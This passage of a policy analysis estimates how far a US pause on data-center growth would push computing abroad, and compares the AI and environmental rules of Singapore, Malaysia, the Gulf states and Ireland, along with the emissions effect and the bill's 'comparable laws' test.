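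Suppose other countries could add 5 GW a year on top of their current plans. That would replace 19% to 28% of the stopped growth, so the pause would avoid roughly three-quarters of the new computing while it lasted. Adding 15 GW a year would replace 58% to 83%. For the first two or three years, 5 GW seems more realistic, since developers would need to find sites, build power plants and train workers. Adding 15 GW a year might be possible later in a long pause, but probably only if chips could move freely.

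Even with a low displacement rate, the most advanced AI could still move out of the United States. Training a leading model takes only a small part of the world's data centers, and a few gigawatts in the Gulf could support very large training runs. But American companies would have less need to train there, because they could train at their existing US sites and serve users from data centers abroad. Foreign rivals can't do this on the same scale, which is one reason the pause might help them less than one would expect from the capacity figures.

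### AI rules and environmental rules abroad

Environmental rules depend on where a data center is, but many AI rules apply to the company or its product. The EU's AI Act, for instance, covers general-purpose models sold in Europe even if the developer trained them elsewhere. If an American company moved a training run to Johor, Malaysian rules would cover the data center's water and power use, but the company would still have to follow European law when it sold the model in Europe, and Congress could still regulate it.

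Relocation is therefore a bigger problem for environmental standards than for AI safety rules, as long as the same companies build the data centers. But if companies with little American or European business build them instead, chip controls would be one of the few ways left for the United States to influence those companies.

The likely destinations differ on both counts:

- Singapore is strict about energy but has mostly relied on voluntary guidance for AI safety. It also has little room for displaced projects.
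- Malaysia has tightened its checks on water and power, and the AI ethics guidelines it published in 2024 were voluntary. Its grid still burns a lot of coal.
- The Gulf states have had few binding AI safety rules. They rely heavily on gas, though the United Arab Emirates gets about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power.
- Ireland follows the EU's AI Act and requires most new data centers to match 80% of their electricity use with new renewable generation. Its grid has no room for large new sites in Dublin.

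The two places with the strictest environmental rules have the least room, so displaced projects would tend to go to the other two. Each unit of electricity in Peninsular Malaysia causes roughly twice the carbon emissions of the American average. This puts h_m, the relative harm of relocated capacity, at about 2, so moving half of the stopped capacity there would cancel the pause's climate benefit. On a gas-fired Gulf grid, h_m would be nearer 1.2 or 1.3, and the pause would still cut emissions unless at least about four-fifths of the capacity moved. These figures compare grid averages, so they would change if the data centers had their own solar farms or gas plants.

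Commerce would find it hard to decide which laws are "comparable". China, for example, has since 2023 required many public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the government before launch. On paper, that is closer to the Sanders bill's requirement for approval before release than anything in American federal law. But China's review mostly concerns political content, and China would be unlikely to meet the bill's conditions on community consent and labor. An ally such as Japan, which regulates AI more lightly, could fail the requirement for approval before release even though American officials trust it far more with the chips.
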